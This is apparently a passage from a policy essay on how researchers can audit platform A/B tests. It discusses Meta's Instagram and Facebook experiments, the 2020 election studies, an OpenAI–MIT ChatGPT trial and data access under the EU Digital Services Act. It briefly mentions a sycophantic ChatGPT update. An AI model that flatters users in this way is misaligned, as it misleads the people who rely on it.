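The commercial results were clearer. Instagram's revenue fell by 1.0%, give or take 0.9 points, and comments fell by 2.1%. The research team tentatively recommended a launch on Instagram, but called it "a judgment call" and cited enthusiasm among policymakers, journalists and academics. A later document also discussed blocking the launch because Daisy had missed commercial targets. According to Wells and colleagues, executives argued to Zuckerberg that a launch would make the company look good. In May 2021, users received a setting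 that let them hide likes. Instagram had tested the effect of hiding likes, which provides little evidence about the effect of an optional setting that many people will never use.

### Facebook's feed without ranking

Bloomberg's *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content* reports that Haugen's documents went to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and, in redacted form, to Congress. News organisations then published parts of them. In *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment*, Kantrowitz (2021) revealed that one of the documents was a report on a test from February 2018. A Facebook researcher had almost entirely turned off the ranking of the News Feed for 0.05% of users, or roughly a million of about two billion.

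When Facebook switched to a reverse-chronological timeline, engagement fell significantly. People hid 50% more posts, and content from Facebook groups rose to the top of their feeds. Facebook still earned more money from people scrolling through the feed, according to findings quoted in Birchtree's *Facebook Switched to a Reverse-Chronological Timeline, Facebook Made More Money*. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that Facebook ranks posts only because ranking earns more money, at least in the short run.

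Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) took the result to mean that everyone's experience had become worse. People did hide more posts, which suggests that they saw more they didn't want. But these outcomes cover only what happened on Facebook, so they don't show whether the people without ranking were calmer, better informed or less hostile to their political opponents.

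Facebook had relied on this kind of evidence for years. A 2014 internal report, "Feed ranking is good", found that people who could turn the algorithm off spent less time in their feeds and posted less, according to ETCentric's *Automated News Feed May Be Good for Facebook and Users*, which summarises Washington Post reporting. In May 2018 an employee gave a presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?" and answered "Probably". The employee wrote that so many experiments had supported ranking that colleagues often took its value as "an article of faith". Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin described the presentation on the news site Gizmodo.

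The company also tested its integrity measures, the systems that remove or demote harmful posts. Thorburn and colleagues note that the leaked documents mention an experiment that removed most of these measures for some users. Another document, an undated internal Facebook post, announces a test of a ranking change linked to how far a post has travelled through a chain of reshares. It lists inflammatory content, misinformation and "essential content" as outcomes, along with engagement and the number of sessions. The content outcomes are closer to public concerns than clicks are, but they measure only what is in the feed, so a fall in misinformation counts as a success whether or not anyone had believed it.

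In *Integrity holdouts*, Meta says it exempts a small subset of rule-breaking content from immediate enforcement to get a baseline for judging its safety systems. Meta holds out posts, whereas Twitter held out people. Meta's design can show how far a harmful post would have spread without enforcement. It is poorly suited to showing how a feed full of such posts affects a person over several months, because any one user will see few of them.

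### Which results become public

A large platform that runs hundreds of tests a week runs at least ten thousand a year. By comparison, After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence* announces a catalogue of 31 internal Meta studies, not all of them experiments, which all became public through leaks or lawsuits. Most of the unseen tests probably concerned trivial matters such as the colour of a button, but outsiders cannot tell how many concerned users' well-being or what the results were.

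Each route to publication favors different results. OpenAI explained its A/B test because the product had failed in public, and its explanation covers only that update. GG had presumably passed through the same process a month earlier, when there was no outcry to prompt an explanation. Whistleblowers and lawyers look for evidence of harm. Companies can publish whatever suits them, although Twitter's example suggests they don't always do so.

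These biases don't cancel out, and they can mislead even if every published result is accurate. Suppose a company tests 100 changes that have no effect on users' mood. With the usual threshold for statistical significance, about five of the tests would appear to show an effect by chance, and two or three of those would look harmful. The company would seem to have repeatedly hurt its users and hidden the evidence if only the harmful results leaked, or to have made a series of improvements if it published only the favourable ones. Readers can't correct for this without knowing how many tests the company ran.

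Selection can also happen before a study is complete. In 2020 Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, which studied the effects of deactivating Facebook and Instagram. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project without publishing the findings, according to court filings by US school districts suing the company. The filings became public in November 2025 (The Jakarta Post, *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook Instagram*, 2025).

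Meta says the study's method was flawed, according to HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression*. Internally, the company had blamed the result on the media narrative about its products. This objection has some merit, because people who give up Facebook know they have done so, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better and answer accordingly. An A/B test in which users don't notice the change largely avoids this problem, and Meta could have run one. Instead it called off further work, so outsiders have a disputed result and no better study to settle it.

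Companies have a reasonable argument for keeping such research private. In August 2021, two US senators asked Facebook for its studies on young people's mental health. Facebook replied with a six-page letter that included none of them and explained that it kept internal research confidential to encourage frank discussion, according to Wells and colleagues. Employees may well write more candidly when they don't expect their words to be published. This is a reason to protect their slides and messages, but a much weaker reason to withhold a table of outcomes or the fact that a test took place. Researchers must know that a test took place before they can use any legal right to its results.

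## Experiments designed jointly by companies and academics

Academics who help design a test at least know it took place. The largest such collaboration is the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, in which Meta and 17 academics ran experiments on both platforms during a presidential campaign. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab later ran a smaller trial of ChatGPT. In these studies, the academics could measure outcomes such as political attitudes and loneliness.

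### Meta's 2020 election experiments

Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and chose 15 colleagues, according to ICPSR, which archives the project's data (*Data from U.S. 2020 Presidential Election Facebook and Instagram Study Now Available* (2023)). The academics and Meta's researchers ran three experiments on people's feeds and a fourth in which people left the platforms.

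*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the feed experiments, which tested whether Facebook polarizes people by surrounding them with others who share their politics. Meta put survey invitations at the top of users' feeds in August and September 2020. People who gave informed consent answered two surveys, and Meta then altered the feeds of a random half of them from 24 September to 23 December. Participants didn't know which half they were in. They received three more surveys during those months, and the researchers linked the answers to Facebook's records of what each person had seen and clicked.

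Facebook has a model that estimates each user's political leaning. For the treatment group, it demoted posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's leaning, including posts that had nothing to do with politics. The average participant in the treatment group saw 92 of these like-minded posts a day, compared with 143 in the control group. Like-minded posts made up 36.2% of the treatment group's feed and 53.7% of the control group's. Most of the freed space went to sources without a clear leaning rather than to sources on the other side.

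This large change in exposure had no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes, including hostility between the parties, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. With 23,377 people in the final sample, Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of more than 0.12 standard deviations on each. They also looked for effects within particular groups, such as people with extreme views or low digital literacy. After they corrected for the number of tests, none of the 272 estimates was statistically significant.

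Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one on both Facebook and Instagram. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more from moderate friends. Polarization and political knowledge did not change significantly over the three months. A third experiment removed reshared posts, those that reach a user because someone else has passed them on. This didn't change political attitudes either, according to an interview with Guess in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

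*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) describes the fourth experiment, which recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers paid a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election, and paid the rest $25 to stay off it for only the first of those weeks. Because the control group also took a break, the two groups differed only in the length of the break and the size of the payment, which made it less likely that more people would drop out of one group than the other.

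Leaving Facebook reduced an index of political participation by 0.167 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram reduced it by 0.090, mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online. Polarization, turnout and belief in the legitimacy of the election barely changed. People who left Facebook knew less about recent news. They may also have become slightly better at recognising misinformation, but this result was not significant after correcting for multiple tests.

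The estimated effect of leaving Facebook on voting was equivalent to 1.3% of Trump voters switching to Biden. It narrowly missed the significance threshold that Allcott and colleagues had set in advance, so the experiment does not rule out an effect that could matter in a close election.

The feed experiments also don't rule out that ranking has political influence. They changed ranked feeds that people had often used for years, and the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues showed that switching an algorithm off may not undo its influence. Nyhan and colleagues also warn that more like-minded content might increase polarization, even though less of it did not reduce polarization. They tested only a reduction because deliberately giving people more would have raised ethical concerns. However, when Piccardi and colleagues showed people on X more or fewer hostile posts, warmth towards the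 other party changed by about the same amount in each direction.

### Who controlled the work

Meta paid for the research and supplied 12 authors for the paper on the chronological feed, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. The academics took no money from the company and chose not to become its temporary employees, as academics often do to get a social media company's raw data. This protected their independence but limited what they could see. They had access to code but not to the raw records of individual users, as the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, explained in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Meta employees ran the analyses on the raw data, according to *The 2020 election on Facebook*, a newsletter from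 CITAP, the research centre of one of the academics.

The academics had more power over the papers, because the academic lead authors had the final say on the analysis plans and the text, and Meta could not block publication. The team also registered its plans before any data became available, so neither side could quietly drop an outcome after seeing the result. The Michigan archive has released de-identified data, so other researchers can check the final calculations, but not how Meta produced those data from its raw records.

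Wagner watched the project from the inside and published a commentary alongside the first papers. Munger's *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* quotes his praise for "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path-breaking studies". But Wagner concluded that the project should not be a model for later ones, because the academics had only "independence by permission". Meta could have refused to collaborate, and it controlled the data the academics depended on. Wagner recommended that researchers in future projects have access to the raw data.

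Wagner found that Meta had mostly kept its promises, according to the news site quoted in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape political views*. One of his reservations was that Meta's researchers, who expected the feed experiments to show no big effects, pushed to finish those papers first. He said one could read this as an attempt to make the first headlines an argument against regulation (University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*). Even if the papers were entirely accurate, the order could mislead the public, especially since the rest came slowly. Before the 2024 election, critics complained that only one more of the promised 16 papers had appeared in the past year, and that Meta had made dubious public statements about the results (Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*).

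The academics' defence is that they were unpaid, they controlled the text and Meta had no veto. The Annenberg School for Communication, where several of them had studied or taught, called their access "no-strings-attached" in an article by Reissman, *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram Impact Democracy*. These terms are a good answer to anyone who suspects that Meta rewrote the findings, but a weaker answer to Wagner's complaint that the company could decide whether outsiders got such terms at all. Tucker has since acknowledged the problem. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, which he wrote with Allen, notes that platforms rarely collaborate on experiments and that, even when they do, later changes to the platform may invalidate the findings.

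### The emergency changes to the feed

While the 2020 study was still running, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election. These were emergency changes to Facebook's ranking meant to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the measures altered the ranked feed that Guess and colleagues had used as their comparison.

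Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues used a different Meta dataset to track views of news on Facebook over about a year. From election day until early March 2021, untrustworthy sources' share of those views was around 24% lower than usual. Bagchi and colleagues concluded that the emergency measures may explain a considerable part of the difference between the feeds.

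As a rough illustration, suppose the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts and the ranked feed 59. If the measures had reduced the number in the ranked feed by 24% throughout the experiment, the normally ranked feed would have contained about 78 (59 ÷ 0.76). Ranking would still have reduced untrustworthy content, but by 22% rather than 41%. The true figure could be higher or lower because the measures probably didn't cover the whole experiment, the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and a surge in election misinformation may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

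The finding on political attitudes is harder to adjust. Random assignment still made the comparison fair, because both groups lived through the same election and differed only in their feeds. But the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious ranked one. If Facebook's normal ranking polarizes people by showing them misinformation, the experiment would have underestimated that effect. Its result is therefore good evidence about Facebook in late 2020, but weaker for an ordinary month.

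The criticism applies less to the other experiments. In the test by Nyhan and colleagues, both groups had a ranked feed, so the measures affected both, and the difference between the groups still came from demoting like-minded posts. Participants in the deactivation experiment could return to Facebook the day after the election, when untrustworthy news had only just begun to decline.

The original authors replied that their results applied to the ranking Facebook used at the time, and that their broader conclusions still stood. They also noted that they had warned in the paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Meta said that it had been open about the emergency measures. According to Courthouse News, Wagner told Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, that Facebook had announced the changes publicly, but that the researchers had not discussed them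 much.

These replies don't fully answer the criticism. Readers couldn't tell from a general warning about other ranking systems that the system had changed during the experiment. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a critique of industry control over such research, objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the measures. The journal evidently thought readers needed to know, since it published an editorial by Thorp and Vinson (2024), *Context matters in social media*. According to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the editorial said that the measures might have affected the paper's conclusions.

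There is no sign that Meta introduced the measures to influence the study, and it had an obvious reason to want a calmer platform after the election. But Bagchi and colleagues are concerned that a company that knows it is being studied could temporarily improve its feed. Academics register their plans in advance, but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. Even in 2024, the public did not know exactly when most of the 63 changes had taken effect. An agreement for a commissioned test could at least require the company to disclose every major change to ranking during the test.

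Some critics argue that the project was unfair to Meta. Another of the project's papers reported that Facebook's ranking increased ideological segregation, the tendency of liberals and conservatives to see different news. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, a blog post whose author also wrote a critical letter in *Science*, argues that the paper greatly overstated ranking's role because it grouped news by website.

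### Collaborations on data and software

The dataset that Bagchi and colleagues used came from an earlier collaboration, Social Science One, which the political scientist Gary King and the legal scholar Nathaniel Persily founded in 2018 to give academics access to Facebook data. Its main dataset covers links that people shared on Facebook and how many users saw or clicked them, with random noise added to protect privacy. Because it covers the whole platform, researchers could use it to detect the fall in untrustworthy news that the experiment had missed, but they can't use it to measure how the news affected anyone's beliefs. It also depends on Facebook's continued cooperation, and when Bagchi and colleagues wrote in September 2024, the company had not updated it since 2022.

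Meta's control of the raw data had limited the academics who worked with it. The Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes worked on this problem. It grew out of the Christchurch Call, an agreement between governments and technology companies to reduce terrorist content online, made after the 2019 attacks on two mosques in New Zealand. In 2022 New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft launched the initiative with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The software lets researchers run an analysis on data that stay on the company's servers and receive only the approved results. This could make it easier to reanalyse existing data, but it doesn't give anyone the right to start a new experiment.

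### OpenAI and MIT's study of ChatGPT

The 28-day trial by Fang and colleagues was a new experiment that needed OpenAI's help. Each participant received a ChatGPT account that OpenAI had set up with text only, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice. The two voice versions differed only in the hidden instructions OpenAI had given the model. The researchers also assigned people to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. These combinations made nine groups, each with about 109 people by the end.

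OpenAI and MIT jointly obtained approval from an ethics board, and researchers from both wrote the paper. Participants agreed to let the researchers analyse their conversations, and OpenAI gave MIT the conversations after removing personal details. The MIT researchers could therefore examine individual exchanges with the chatbot, whereas Meta's academic partners never had the raw records of individual users.

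The trial measured loneliness, time spent socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, which means compulsive use that harms other parts of life. People who used either voice version ended up slightly less lonely than people who used text, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. They were also slightly less dependent on the chatbot, by 0.07 points with the neutral voice and 0.11 with the engaging one on a scale from 1 to 5. People who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than those who chose their own topics.

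The results are also difficult to interpret because the analysis held constant the time people spent with ChatGPT, which the version itself affected. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Someone who used ChatGPT for six minutes a day was therefore typical of the engaging-voice group but unusually keen for the text group, and people in the two groups with the same usage may have differed in ways that nobody measured. Adjusting for time loses some of the protection that random assignment gives against such differences. It also leaves out any harm or benefit that the voice caused by making conversations longer. An auditor would want to include that effect, so the unadjusted difference between the groups would be a better starting point.

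Dropout may have distorted the results further. Of 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 finished and met the rules for inclusion. Those rules excluded anyone who missed three days in a row within a week or used the wrong version of the chatbot. If people who disliked a version were more likely to leave, the results from those who remained would make that version look better than it was. In Meta's like-minded experiment, by contrast, 82.6% of eligible participants completed at least one survey after the election.

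OpenAI paired the trial with a study of ordinary ChatGPT use. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional involvement, such as seeking support or expressing affection, without any human reading them. To follow heavy users of ChatGPT's advanced voice feature, the researchers added each day's 1,000 most active users to the sample. Even among about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English, the majority rarely or never showed most of these signs. A small number showed some of the signs in more than half of their conversations.

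The two studies give another example of how usage records can mislead. In ordinary use, most signs of emotional involvement were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. But in the trial, which assigned the voice feature at random, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice conversations were more emotional. They suggest that people who want an emotional connection tend to choose voice. An analyst with only the usage records might have concluded that the voice feature caused the emotional involvement.

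### Recruited participants and ordinary users

OpenAI could have tried different voices on ordinary users without telling them, as it does in its A/B tests. Phang and colleagues reject this approach for research on emotional well-being. They say that users should know about such experiments and choose whether to join, especially when researchers are looking for harm. Facebook's widely criticized emotional contagion study had altered the feeds of almost 700,000 people without asking them.

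Consent also lets researchers learn more. Allcott and colleagues could match participants to public voting records, and 5,691 of the Facebook users allowed them to track the other apps and websites they used. The tracking showed that people who left Facebook spent about 8 more minutes a day on other social apps, such as YouTube and Snapchat, a shift that Facebook's own logs would not have recorded.

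The disadvantage is that very few people agree to take part. These are the figures for the deactivation experiment:

| Stage | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Received an invitation | 10.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Clicked on it | 673,388 | 319,271 |
| Consented and were willing to deactivate | 52,821 | 51,955 |
| Entered the main analysis | 19,857 | 15,585 |

On Facebook, only about one in 530 invited users entered the main analysis, partly because the researchers left out people who used the platform for 15 minutes a day or less. The sample was more liberal and more interested in politics than Facebook's users in general. The researchers gave some people's answers more weight to correct for differences in party, race, education and activity, but they couldn't correct for everything. The results don't include people who would not give up Instagram for $150, and leaving may affect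 those people most.

An ordinary A/B test avoids this kind of selection because the company assigns users without waiting for volunteers. This advantage holds only for outcomes that the system records automatically. If an auditor has to ask people how they feel, some won't answer. Phang and colleagues warn of this selection bias in their own survey of 4,076 ChatGPT users, who had chosen to answer a pop-up.

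Recruited participants may also behave differently from ordinary users. People in the ChatGPT trial had to talk to it every day, often about a topic or in a voice they hadn't chosen. Phang and colleagues expect this to have reduced emotional involvement, which is usually voluntary. People in the deactivation experiment knew that they had left the platform, a weakness it shared with Meta's Project Mercury. The feed experiments were closer to an ordinary A/B test in this respect.

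For chatbots, the most serious limitation may be that trials have too few heavy users. No one in the trial averaged half an hour a day, although Fang and colleagues were watching for extreme use. If the chatbot mainly harms people who talk to it for hours, such a trial could miss almost all of the harm. A company can find these people in its records and invite them to a trial, which outsiders can't do on their own.

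## What the Digital Services Act gives researchers

Meta and OpenAI could both have refused to work with the academics who studied them. The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a way to get company data without relying on such goodwill. Article 40(4) of the Act covers data that companies keep private, but researchers could make little use of it until 29 October 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules came into force. Those rules, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), list "the results of A/B tests" among the data that researchers can request.

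On paper, researchers now have a legal right to reanalyse companies' past tests, but the Act probably doesn't let them order new ones. By mid-September 2026, almost a year after the data-access rules came into force, no researcher had received any data under them.

### Who can apply, and for what

Article 40 applies only to very large online platforms (VLOPs) and very large online search engines (VLOSEs). These are services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated under the Act, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. Before the Act, such companies could withhold any information they chose, and evidence about how their algorithms affect society was very scarce, according to *The legal significance of independent research based on Article 40 DSA* (2024).

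Article 40(12) lets researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, apply directly to a company for data that anyone can see on its platform, such as public posts. They don't need a regulator's approval. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), a guide from the Commission's research service, lists the conditions, which include disclosing who funds the work and protecting personal data. In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok were not giving researchers adequate access to public data. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that the Commission has also fined X €120 million in a decision partly about researchers' access. Public data show what circulates on a platform but not which version of the feed each user had, so they are of little use for reanalysing an A/B test.

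Researchers who want private data must use the stricter procedure in Article 40(4). A national regulator must approve them as vetted researchers, who can receive particular data for a particular project. Vetted researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and promise to publish their results free of charge. They don't have to work in the EU, as the Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* points out, but the risk they study must be in the EU.

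That risk must also be "systemic", meaning one of the broad dangers that the Act requires the largest services to assess. These include negative effects on elections, fundamental rights, minors and public health, and serious harm to people's mental well-being. Most influence audits would concern at least one of them. A project can also test whether a company's measures against such a risk are working.

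### One application, step by step

Suppose a psychologist at a university in Vienna wants the individual survey answers from Project Daisy, Instagram's test of hidden like counts. The leaked averages showed almost no change in how younger users felt, but she wants to know whether hiding likes helped the teenagers who compared themselves with others most. Minors and mental well-being are on the Act's list of risks, though she would have to explain why a test from several years ago is evidence about a risk in Europe today.

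She applies through the Commission's online portal. Every EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, the authority that applies the Act there. She can send her application to Austria's coordinator or, because Meta has its EU headquarters in Dublin, to Ireland's, Coimisiún na Meán. If she chooses Austria's, it will forward the application to Coimisiún na Meán with an initial assessment. Coimisiún na Meán decides either way.

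In her application, she has to prove that she works for the university, declare her independence and disclose her funding. She must also describe the data she wants and explain why she needs them and how she will keep them secure. Since the answers are personal data, she also needs a legal ground under EU privacy law. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* adds that applicants must first consider whether public data would be enough.

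If the coordinator agrees, it sends Meta a reasoned request, which is a formal demand for specific data by a set date and under set conditions. It also publishes an overview on the portal, where later applicants can see it.

Meta can then ask the coordinator to amend the request, but only on the grounds that it doesn't have access to the data or that providing them would create significant vulnerabilities in its security or in the protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets. Either way, the Act requires Meta to propose an alternative, such as other data that would serve the same purpose. Commercial interests alone don't justify a refusal, but the delegated regulation treats them as a reason for stricter conditions of access. For a test as old as Daisy, missing data may be the bigger obstacle, because the regulation doesn't require companies to keep records of past tests.

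If Meta disagrees with the coordinator's answer, it can ask for mediation, which the coordinator may decline. If the coordinator accepts, Meta pays for the mediation, and the coordinator's decision stands if the two sides can't agree.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Coordinator | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
| Ask for an amendment | Company | 15 days |
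| Decide on the amendment | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Company | 5 working days |
| Choose a mediator and begin | Both | 20 working days |
| Mediate | Both | 40 working days |

If the company uses every step and everyone takes the full time allowed, the process lasts nearly eight months, and a court case could make it longer. In Ireland, a company that thinks the researcher isn't entitled to any data may have to appeal as soon as it receives the reasoned request, according to an article by the law firm Matheson on Mondaq.

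The coordinator also decides how the psychologist will access the data. Meta might send them to her, or she might have to work in a secure processing environment, a protected computer system where she can analyse the data but not take them away. Meta or a third party can run this system, and whoever runs it must provide enough computing power and log the researchers' activity. If Meta ran it, the company might be able to see from the logs which analyses she had tried before she published anything.

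Even so, she would be better placed in two ways than the academics who worked on Meta's 2020 election study. They never had individual users' raw records, but the delegated regulation lists individual histories of what people saw and did among the data a researcher can request. It also requires companies to provide the documentation researchers need to understand the data, such as changelogs, which record changes to a system. A good changelog would have shown when Meta's emergency measures altered the ranked feed during the experiment.

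### Finding a test to ask for

The psychologist knows about Project Daisy only because a whistleblower leaked the documents. To help researchers learn what data exists without relying on leaks, the regulation requires each company to publish a catalogue that describes the data they can request and how the company organises it. The company must update the catalogue regularly. It should especially cover data about the systemic risks the company identified in its annual risk assessment and about its measures against them.

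But a catalogue does not have to be complete, and a company can base it on documents it wrote for other readers, such as advertisers or app developers. Because the catalogue describes types of data, a company could arguably comply by saying that it holds the results of experiments, without listing any. In a keynote in September 2026, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, called the catalogues underdeveloped and highly superficial, according to notes published by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. She said researchers have to imagine what data a platform might hold.

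Researchers may request data that is missing from a company's catalogue, but they must describe the data and show that the request is necessary and proportionate. A researcher who asks for one test has to guess correctly that it exists, while one who asks for all of a company's tests risks being refused for asking too much.

Researchers can use several sources to guess well. A company's risk assessment may cite a test as evidence that a safeguard works. Companies sometimes mention tests in public, as OpenAI did when it explained its sycophantic update. Bruns reports that Weller also recommended a map of platforms' internal data by Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute.

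A researcher could also describe a kind of test without naming one, for example every test of Instagram's feed since 2023 in which Meta asked users under 18 about their mood. Or they could request only a list of such tests, with the dates, versions and outcomes, then apply again for the data behind the most interesting ones. They would have to go through the procedure twice, but a list contains no personal data and would be hard to call disproportionate.

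A researcher who has found the right test may still not get the data they need. Recital 13 of the regulation mentions "the results of A/B tests", but recitals only help interpret a law and don't create obligations of their own. This one gives the results as an example of data about testing new features before their release. A long-term holdout continues after release, so it doesn't quite fit that description, although nothing suggests that the list of examples is complete.

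"Results" could also mean a table of averages. Neither the Act nor the regulation defines "data", and Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms exploit this gap by treating data as aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. Such a platform might offer the psychologist only the averages from Project Daisy, most of which she already has. She could reasonably reply that the same recital mentions records of individual users, but she should explicitly request the individual answers and the record of which version each user received.

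### Whether researchers can demand a new experiment

Instagram later introduced an optional setting for hiding likes, which Project Daisy did not test. The psychologist may find that no data exist on how this setting affects teenagers. Could she use Article 40(4) to make Instagram run the experiment?

The wording suggests that she couldn't. The article requires companies to "provide access to data", as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. In its explanatory memorandum to the delegated regulation, the European Commission describes this as access to "the data they hold". An experiment would be a much larger demand, because the company would have to change its product for some users and then record what happened.

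A company can also ask for a data request to be amended when it doesn't have access to the data, and recital 21 gives "non-existence of the requested data" as an example of a valid justification. That justification would cover the results of an experiment that nobody has run.

The best argument on the other side is that the article exists to help researchers understand systemic risks and judge the impact of companies' measures against them. This often involves causal questions, and if a company has never tested a risky feature, its existing data may not be enough to answer them. A right that covers only existing data may then fail to achieve its purpose, and it rewards the company for not testing.

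This is a good reason to change the law, but it isn't a convincing reading of the current one. Article 40(4) limits what researchers may do with the data by giving them access for the "sole purpose" of research on systemic risk. It does not require companies to provide whatever would serve that purpose.

When a company says it lacks the data, the coordinator must consider whether the lack is permanent or temporary. The provision on temporary lack most naturally covers data that the company will soon have anyway, or that a technical problem has made temporarily unavailable. A lawyer could still argue that it also covers missing results that Instagram could produce within two months.

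The history of the regulation also counts against a right to new experiments. Knott and colleagues had asked for new tests as well as reanalysis before the Commission published its draft in October 2024, which drew 109 responses. The final text mentions the results of A/B tests but has no procedure for proposing, approving or running a new one. It also has no rule on who would check that an experiment was safe for users, and one would expect such a rule if the Commission had meant to allow experiments. The Commission might not have had the power to allow them, because its task under the Act was to set the conditions for sharing data, not for creating it.

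Article 40(4) very probably lets researchers reanalyze A/B tests that a company has already run, but not require the company to run new ones. No Digital Services Coordinator or court appears to have ruled on the question.

Reanalysis can still produce new findings. A company's records show which version each user received and what that user did for months afterwards. A researcher could link these records to measure an outcome the company never examined, such as whether teenagers with hidden likes used Instagram less late at night. The company would already hold the necessary data, even if nobody had combined them.

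Researchers might be able to add their own survey to a company's test. Under the delegated regulation, they are expected to combine the requested data with data from other sources. They could recruit Instagram users, ask about their mood and, with their consent, request records of which version each person had. The company would assign the versions at random, as usual, and the survey would supply the missing data on mood. This would work only if the version a person had didn't affect whether they answered the survey.

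This approach has practical problems. The researchers would have to survey people during the test or soon afterwards, so they would need to know or guess when it was running. They would also need many volunteers if one of the groups was small. With a holdout of 1% of users, for example, a survey of 10,000 people would include only about 100 from the holdout. A test that divided users equally would be much more useful.

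### The first year of applications

Researchers haven't yet had the chance to try any of this. Article 40(4) should have been available from 17 February 2024, and the Berlin research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch submitted a request that day about the use of chatbots before the European elections. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, problems implementing the rules then delayed the procedure by 20 months, until long after the elections.

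A team of two computer scientists and one legal scholar from two Dutch universities applied as soon as the portal finally opened on 28 October 2025. They wanted to study how people had made money from political content on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that were hard to get through TikTok's existing research tools. They also asked for private data, including reported content and internal moderation guidelines, but not for any A/B tests.

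On 19 February 2026 Coimisiún na Meán rejected the application on five of seven counts. Two of the applicants, Goanta and Iamnitchi, explain why in *If at first you don't succeed*. The coordinator was not satisfied with their evidence of independence from commercial interests, their security arrangements, their reasons for wanting the data and the period covered, or their account of what they would publish. Although they worked full-time at universities, they had also failed to prove that they qualified as vetted researchers, because their documents were not in one of the coordinator's official languages.

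Two of the applicants had taken part in a pilot project on how the procedure should work. They had sent the application to the Dutch coordinator and expected Dutch administrative law to apply, but the coordinator's assessment was only a non-binding opinion, and Irish law alone governed the decision. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure, not as a grant proposal, and to involve their university's lawyers and security experts from the start.

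Some of these failures would be easy to avoid next time, because a second team would know to translate its documents and coordinators have since published guidance. But a project that compares several platforms will still need a separate application for each, and one national authority will still handle most of the work because most of the large platforms are established in Ireland. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept that strict checks are reasonable for such sensitive data. The rejection is little evidence of how companies will respond, because TikTok never received a reasoned request.

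By 19 May 2026, coordinators had received 49 applications, mostly for data from social media platforms. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) lists AI features among the subjects, alongside illegal content and advertising. In *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, Brandstätter (2026) reports a Commission official saying at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access but national regulators were getting closer to granting it.

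Two accounts from September 2026 seem to disagree about whether coordinators had approved any applications under Article 40(4). Bruns reports from Weller's keynote on 16 September that they had not. But on 4 September, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that AlgorithmWatch was already using its access as a vetted researcher to study Google's AI Overviews.

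The Commission official was almost certainly right to say in the keynote that nobody had access. Vermeulen and Lemoine link to a press release from October 2025, seven months before the keynote, in which AlgorithmWatch announces only that it is requesting data from Google. The group had sent its application to the German coordinator, which still had to assess it.

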